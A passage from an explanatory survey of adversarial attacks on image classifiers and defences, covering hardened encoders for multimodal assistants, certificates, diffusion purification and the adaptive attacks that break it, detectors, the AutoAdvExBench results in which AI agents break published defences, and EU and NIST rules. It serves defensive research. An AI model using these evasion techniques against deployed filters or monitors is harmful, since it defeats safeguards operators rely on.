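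Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that an image classifier's hidden layers compute from the picture, much as in the LPIPS measure used in the 2021 competition. During training, the attack may change the pixels by any amount as long as the features stay close to those of the original, so it can mix noise, warping and recolouring without the designers having to list them.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on their unforeseen attacks, using ResNet-50 networks and 100 ImageNet classes. It scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on a norm. Adding a penalty for variation in the network's higher-level features raised this to 29.5%. These gains are small for a method meant to cover unseen attacks, and the network still misclassified about seven in ten attacked images.

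Defending directly against attacks limited by perceptual distance is also hard. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was only 9.8% accurate when the attacker could use an entire perceptual budget. If a neural network measures the distance, an attacker can also search for images that the network scores as close to the original but that look different to people. Training on these images would teach the classifier to keep a label that no longer fits.

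Other methods train on a wider mixture of images. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues combined adversarial training at 8/255 with PixMix, which blends training photographs with fractals and other patterned pictures. This raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and also improved accuracy on unaltered images. PixMix alone scored only 15%, so it is not a substitute for adversarial training. Adding 50 million generated images raised UA2 to about 51% for both norms, but the team also used a smaller training budget for those networks.

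They report a far larger gain, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for a method that learns which noise to train on so that the network resists several norms at once. The baseline looks too low, because elsewhere in the paper ordinary L2 training scores 45.8% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark with the same kind of network. Measured against that score, the improvement would be about five points.

Covering several norms is hard partly because attacks under a single norm can look different from one another. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks limited by the L1 norm, the total size of all the changes, in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* These attacks usually change a few pixel values a lot. When the researchers also capped each change at 32/255 or less, attacks on ordinary models spread their changes more widely and typically kept 97% of their success. The right cap varied between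 attacks and models, and was least predictable for adversarially trained models.

### Hardened encoders for AI assistants

The attacks on AI assistants move the vector that the image encoder produces, so a natural defence is to make that vector harder to move. A method called FARE does this by retraining an existing encoder. For each training image, it searches for the small change that moves the vector furthest, then trains the encoder to give the changed image nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. FARE needs no labels, and because it hardly moves the vectors for ordinary images, the language model that receives them can stay as it is.

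*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a 2025 paper on using extra computation at answering time to improve robustness, applied FARE to the open multimodal model InternVL 3.5. Training took 9,000 steps on one machine with four graphics processors, far less computation than building such a model takes. To save time, the researchers used only two attack steps per training step. Qin and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that training with so few attack steps can leave a network with no robustness against a stronger attack, so a model hardened this way needs a demanding test. The test set had only 200 images. The researchers ran it 30 times, which averages out variation in the model's answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing on so few images.

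Qian and Kang's shopping experiment gives a better idea of the benefit. Adversarially trained encoders stopped only about a third of the attacks that had worked, far fewer than a simple price check did.

### What a certificate proves

Every robust accuracy given so far is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might lower it. A certificate removes this uncertainty for one image at a time by proving that no change within a stated radius can alter the model's prediction.

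Khan and colleagues explain a simple kind. A prototype classifier stores some typical examples of each class and gives an image the label of the nearest one. Suppose an image is 3.0 units from the nearest prototype of its own class and 5.4 units from the nearest prototype of any other class. A change of size $r$ can increase the first distance by at most $r$ and reduce the second by at most $r$. The label can't change unless the two distances meet, so every change smaller than

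$$r = \frac{5.4 - 3.0}{2} = 1.2$$

is safe.

Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows, so modern versions compare vectors from a neural network. The certificate then covers changes to the vector, but a tiny change to the pixels might move the vector a long way. To limit this, the designer needs a Lipschitz constant $K$, which guarantees that the vector never moves more than $K$ times as far as the pixels do. The safe radius in pixels is then $r/K$, which is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale when $K = 4$. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 change of that size, spread evenly, alters each value by only about 0.2 out of 255.

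Small radii are a common problem with certificates. Computing the exact constant is intractable even for two-layer networks, so designers use an overestimate, which makes the radius smaller than it could be. Forcing the constant down makes the network less able to tell pictures apart, and a network that gives every picture the same label has the lowest possible constant, zero. Khan and colleagues encourage a low constant by penalising violations at randomly sampled points during training. They acknowledge that this makes their robustness empirical, because violations may exist between the sampled points.

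RobustBench includes one model that is proven robust on 32.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack showed that the true figure is at most 32.6%, so the proven bound is very tight. But the model labels only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly. Certificates can also use perceptual distance. Khan and colleagues cite a prototype classifier with 80.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 40.5% certified accuracy within a perceptual budget. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 9.8% at the same budget.

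None of this constrains an attacker who makes a new picture. A certificate covers only images close to one that the model already labels correctly, and a picture from a generator may be far from every such image. The operator could compute a certificate for the new picture too, but it would prove only that the model gives nearby images the same label, and that label may be wrong. This is how Song and colleagues' generated digits could fool two certified networks.

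### Whether broader training will close the gap

The case for optimism is that ordinary progress in image recognition has already improved robustness to unseen attacks. A standard ResNet-50 scores 1.6% on UA2. ConvNeXt-V2 networks, which also never trained on attacks, score 9.8% with 29 million parameters and 19.1% with 198 million. The older ConvNeXt-V1, which lacks their self-supervised pretraining, scores 10.6% at the larger size. Over the same period, robustness to small changes hardly improved without adversarial training. If varied data teaches a network what objects look like under many conditions, it should help against attacks nobody has thought of yet, and more data should help further. The rise in ImageNet-A scores from about 2% to over 90% also supports this view.

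However, the best of these models still fails on nearly three quarters of the attacked pictures. Training directly on more kinds of attack has also been disappointing, and Kang and colleagues found it hard to improve on plain L2 training by adding other attacks. A benchmark of eight attacks can't represent everything an attacker might try, and Mao and colleagues defeated two nearly perfect entries by chaining attacks that each entry could resist individually. The scaling estimates are discouraging even for one norm on tiny pictures.

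The second case is currently the stronger one for an attacker who can compute gradients or send many queries. Each new family of changes gives the attacker another set of settings to search, and the classifier's accuracy falls as the search continues. The advertisers on Tieba, however, used fixed distortions such as noise and blur. Kaufmann and colleagues found that without optimisation their own attacks had only a moderate effect, much like ordinary image corruptions. Broader training could therefore considerably hinder crude attackers while doing much less against skilled ones.

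An operator can also retrain after seeing a new trick, as the makers of ad blockers do when advertisers alter the pixels of their ads. How well this works depends on which side is faster. The advertiser only has to find another distortion that customers will put up with, while the defender has to notice it, collect examples and retrain the model, using up to nine times the usual computation per step.

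## Cleaning, detecting and refusing suspicious images

Retraining a classifier after every new attack is slow, so some defences leave it unchanged and add separate programs. One can clean each image before classification, and another can refuse images that look like attacks. Evtimov and colleagues preferred this arrangement in the deployed systems they studied because engineers could update these programs faster than the model.

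### Adding noise and removing it again

DiffPure, the cleaning method that *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced, uses a ready-made diffusion model and needs no attacked images for training. It first mixes the image $x$ with random noise $u$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{1-v}\; x + \sqrt{v}\; u,$$

where $v$, between 0 and 1, sets the share of noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The idea is that the noise swamps the attacker's changes, and that the diffusion model, which learned from ordinary images, rebuilds the picture without them. With too little noise the attack survives, and with too much the content of the picture disappears.

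On a CIFAR-10 image, 100 of the usual 1,000 noise steps give a $v$ of about 0.10. The noise then typically changes each pixel value by about 41 out of 255, five times as much as an attack with a budget of 8. But random changes mostly cancel, so in the linear classifier from the first section, the attack would still shift the score about ten times as much as the noise over the image's 3,072 values. The denoising step therefore has to remove most of the attack's effect.

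Purification, which tries to clean an image before it is classified, seems to do less than its designers hoped. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the attacker's changes. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random noise in advance, and concluded that they can't really remove an attack. Their protection comes from the randomness, which makes it hard for an attacker to work out which way to change the image.

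### Attacks that take the defence into account

DiffPure's designers reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). That is close to the best adversarially trained model's 73.7%, but earlier defences of this kind had a poor record.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had just been accepted at a leading machine learning conference, all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient unusable, so standard attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. The researchers broke six of these completely, leaving accuracies of 0% to 9%, and reduced the seventh to 55%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on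 this effect, kept 47% accuracy.

A defence can spoil the gradient in several ways, and the researchers had a remedy for each. Some defences include a step that has no usable gradient, such as reducing an image to a few colours. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, the cleaned image $g(x)$ usually looks much like $x$. The attacker can therefore run the cleaning step as normal but leave it out when computing the gradient:

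$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps. Against randomized defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, the same method that made the printed turtle fool the classifier from every angle. When a defence repeats a computation so often that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables.

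Their paper also lists signs that an evaluation is too weak: a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps, an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Another sign is that an attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails, even though the attacker could simply replace the picture.

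### How purification scored in later tests

DiffPure is hard to attack because the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Its designers used a numerical approximation to save memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the gradient through a shorter version of the denoising process and averaged it over 20 random runs. Their attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.8%, from 74.4% under the designers' approximation. That is about the level of the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues.

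They also tested other cleaning methods. The table compares their attack with the 2018 shortcut, which leaves the cleaning step out of the gradient. All figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | Attack using the shortcut | Attack through the cleaning step |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that the shortcut fails here because a diffusion model changes even a clean image considerably. The shortcut still works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image. A fifth defence, SODEF, lowered the classifier's score under the better attack from 53.7% to 49.3%.

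AutoAttack missed much of this weakness, leaving DiffPure at 63.6% when given the same gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several later studies that also found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

Stronger attacks have lowered the scores further. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier that started from 64 correctly classified images. In the worst case, the classifier got only nine of them right after 100 steps. The attack took two large graphics processors two days, so the computation required gives such a defence some protection. *TARO* (2026) reports results for DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes and limits perceptual distance instead of a norm. A version of DiffPure scored 0.0% against it, although two newer purifiers scored much higher. Smooth changes resemble the natural variation in photographs, so a denoiser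 tends to leave them in, and an attacker who isn't limited to small perturbations has many such changes to choose from.

Cleaning methods that need little compute also do badly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. JPEG compression lowered accuracy on ordinary pages by three points. Under attack, accuracy with compression was 40.0% when the attacker had not planned for it, but 8.3% when the attack was designed for it. With a noise-based method, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 60 pages, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance.

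### A detector that attacks the image itself

A detector accepts or refuses an image rather than trying to recover the right label. The operator can send refused images to a person or ask the user for further proof of identity. Most detectors check for a statistical oddity in attacked images, and an attacker who knows what they measure can avoid it. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with a partial guarantee.

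It relies on the margin $q$, the lead of the top class's score over the runner-up's. To change a label, an attacker first has to use up the original image's lead, $q(x)$, and then build a lead $q(\hat{x})$ for the wrong class. If the network's scores have a Lipschitz constant $L$, then for a change $\delta$ measured by the L2 norm

$$q(x) + q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \|\delta\|.$$

A successful attack within a small budget $\epsilon$ therefore can't have a large lead. The operator can catch every such attack by refusing all images whose lead is below $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$. For a network with $L = 1$, this threshold is 0.14 at a budget of 0.1 and 0.71 at a budget of 0.5. The rule also refuses ordinary images whose lead is below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, it refused 10.5% of ordinary images at the smaller budget and 58.5% at the larger.

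Most networks have no known, useful value of $L$, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each incoming image $z$. The detector runs its own ten-step attack on $z$ within the budget, which gives an altered copy $z'$, and measures how far the lead of $z$'s label has dropped. In the simpler of their two detectors the estimate is

$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon},$$

and the detector refuses the image if $q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\, L' \epsilon$. Putting the first formula into the second leaves only $q(z') \le 0$. The detector thus refuses an image exactly when its own attack can take away the label's lead. An image that somebody has already attacked should fail this test, because the original, which has a different label, lies within the budget. But an ordinary photograph fails it too if somebody could attack it within that budget.

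The second detector also searches for a nearby image with a larger lead, and it refuses nearly the same images as the first. It caught at least 99% of standard attacks in every setting below. The table gives its false alarm rate, the share of ordinary images it refused.

| L2 budget | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training |
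|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 29.9% | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 23.7% | 8.2% | 75.8% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 32.8% | 15.4% | 93.6% | 32.2% |
| 1.0 | 53.5% | 26.6% | not reported | not reported |

These budgets are tiny compared with the L2 norm of about 12 for an attack that changes every pixel value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 8 out of 255.

Under the L-infinity norm the detector is close to useless. On CIFAR-10 its false alarm rate was 80% at a budget of 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network's Lipschitz constant is much larger in this norm. An attack at 2/255 can change the label of almost any image on an undefended network, so almost every image fails the test. The last column of the table also shows that the detector raises few false alarms only if the classifier is already fairly robust. Florian Tramèr had earlier argued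 on theoretical grounds that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack designed to maximize the wrong class's lead. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of attempts both changed the label and got past the second detector. The guarantee was weaker than this suggests, covering 63.8% of successful standard attacks at a budget of 0.1 but only 11.6% of successful adaptive ones. A slower estimate of $L$ raised the latter share to 92.6%. The attack also did not exploit an obvious weakness. An attacker who knows the detector could look for images around which its ten-step search fails, for example because the gradient there is misleading.

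Speed also matters for a large service. The second detector took 0.42 seconds per ImageNet photograph, so checking a million uploads would take one graphics processor nearly five days.

### A promising defence and its re-evaluation

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to reach record robustness without adversarial training. The classifier receives several copies of an image at once, with different resolutions and random noise, shifts and colour changes. It then combines predictions from several of its layers. When an attack causes the last layer to classify a dog as a car, the middle layers often still contain evidence of the dog. A voting rule prevents any single layer from deciding the result.

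Under AutoAttack at 8/255, they reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, well above the best results of the time. They also found that when they attacked their own model, the changes looked like parts of the target class instead of noise, and they suggested that a model with this property will also be robust.

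Three months later, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), a team that included Carlini and Tramèr, tested the defence again in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with the published code and got 62% and 48% accuracy under AutoAttack. To check whether the attack was working, they changed the model's final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation on the changed model. The evaluation found an adversarial example only 60% of the time.

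The randomness and the voting rule had made the gradient unreliable. Using only existing techniques, the team built their attack on a copy of the model with a plain average in place of the voting rule. They averaged the gradients over many random runs, then applied the attack to the real defence. Robust accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. They tested only 100 images per dataset, but the drop is much larger than the uncertainty. They did not test the adversarially trained version because its designers had not released it.

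The first version of the re-evaluation also had an error. The attack ran in stages, and the program measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the budget. Fort found the mistake. For the corrected version, the team saved the attacked images to disk and wrote a separate program to check them.

### Letting AI systems test defences

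Much of this work is routine for an expert, so AI agents may be able to take it over. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a small perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its original value.

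In March 2025, the agent that did best on the 51 published defences, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of them. Most of its failures came before any attack began, as it got only 31 defences to run in the required form and 22 to produce a gradient. For 13 of those 22, a single gradient step worked. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. An attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

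In the final version of their paper, from July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the simplified ones. All the agents together broke 37% and 87%. Old libraries and messy code caused many of the agents' failures, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so current agents would probably break considerably more. Agents have also begun to invent attacks on language models that work better than the published ones.

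Simpler tools can check for signs that a defence spoils the gradient, without having to break the defence. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes one that flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to do this. With only 12 cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 100%. A designer could run such a check before publishing a defence, and an attacker could use the same agents to look for a way through. But the benchmark's attacks all stay within a small perturbation budget, so passing it would be little evidence that a defence can handle a blurred or recoloured picture.

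### Watching accounts and limiting answers

A service operator has information that a classifier doesn't, such as who sent an image and what else they have sent. The operator can store a short numerical summary of each recent image and raise an alarm when the summaries of new images are repeatedly close to earlier ones, as they are in a query attack. Evtimov and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner for detecting and blocking such queries. They also suggest cutting users off after several suspicious inputs, but they don't measure how much either approach would help.

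A lockout after ten similar images would interrupt even the 2026 attack that needed about 20 queries. But the attacker could spread those queries over 20 accounts, so the operator would have to compare images across accounts. A lockout could also block honest customers who send long series of similar pictures, such as frames from a video. Monitoring does not help against a transfer attack.

Rate limits and hiding scores are much less useful defences than they were. In the 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by about 230, and a rate limit could then stretch the attack to months. The 2026 attack needs few queries and only the top label, so neither measure would hinder it much. Both may still help against an attacker who needs one particular wrong label.

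### Combining checks

Attacks are harder when they must fool several different checks at once, as with the price check in Qian and Kang's shopping test, and Evtimov and colleagues recommend models that check each other. They also noticed that a physical adversarial object tends to work in some video frames and fail in others, so a label that keeps changing may be a sign of an attack.

The gain from combining checks depends on the checks failing on different images, but the four commercial filters missed many of the same advertisements on Tieba and Weibo. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) studied a defence that classifies several transformed copies of an image and combines the answers. This defence was also less robust than expected once the attack took the transformations into account.

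Adding models can even introduce weaknesses. In the deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues often traced problems to the code that combined several models' outputs. If the first model failed to stop an invalid image, the next ones processed it and behaved unpredictably, which gave an attacker clues about the system. Programs that screen out invalid inputs were also cruder than the models they protected, partly because they lacked training data. Standard image collections, for instance, don't distinguish a real road sign from a printed or projected one.

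### How many false alarms each catch costs

Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images. Among 10,000 images it catches 0.9 attacks on average and raises 99.99 false alarms, or about 111 false alarms for each real catch. If $q$ is the share of attacks, the general formula is

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{catches}} = \frac{(1-q) \times \text{false alarm rate}}{q \times \text{detection rate}}.$$

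The table shows the results of applying it to this detector, to two such detectors together, and to the second detector of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues at its smallest ImageNet budget. The figures for the pairs assume the two detectors make independent mistakes.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1% | 111 |
| Two, refusing if either flags the image | 99% | 1.99% | 201 |
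| Two, refusing only if both flag it | 81% | 0.01% | 1.2 |
| Lipschitz-margin detector, vision transformer | 100% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Lipschitz-margin detector, ResNet-50 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 943 |

Real detectors tend to wrongly flag the same unusual images, so requiring both to agree removes fewer false alarms than it would if their errors were independent. If the second detector also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, there would be about 62 false alarms per catch instead of 1.2.

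These numbers determine whether people can review the doubtful images. On a million uploads a day, the single detector flags about 10,090 images. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take 28 hours and find 90 attacks. The reviewers would not see the ten attacks that the detector missed. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied had the same gap.

False alarms matter less when the response is mild. A service can ask a flagged user to take another photograph or confirm their identity, which takes an honest user a few seconds. It can also judge accounts instead of single images. If a detector's false alarms are independent and occur on 1% of honest images, an honest customer who sends 20 images has only about one chance in 1,000 of triggering it three times or more. A query attack using 20 attacked images would trigger it about 18 times. An honest customer whose pictures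 are all unusual in the same way would still risk being flagged, because the false alarms would not be independent.

### Why updates take time

Evtimov and colleagues found that retraining a model on examples of a known attack is a slower fix than it seems. Other software often expects the model's outputs to follow a particular pattern, and some systems store those outputs for later use. Engineers then have to run the old model alongside the new one until the new one has produced enough data, so known weaknesses can last a long time.

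Evtimov and colleagues also propose a shared public database of failures, like the one software companies use for security flaws. An operator could then train on attacks already used against others. Attackers could read the database too, but those who had invented an attack would already know about it.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

NIST's voluntary 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning gives developers a common vocabulary and sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur. It singles out three defences against altered inputs: adversarial training, formal proofs and randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. It warns that such defences reduce accuracy or take more computing time, and it sets no minimum level of robustness.

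Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes identifying people remotely by their faces, but not ordinary content filtering or image labelling. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That wording sets no perturbation budget, so it covers crude distortions as well as subtle ones. The article also sets no numerical standard.

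As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.
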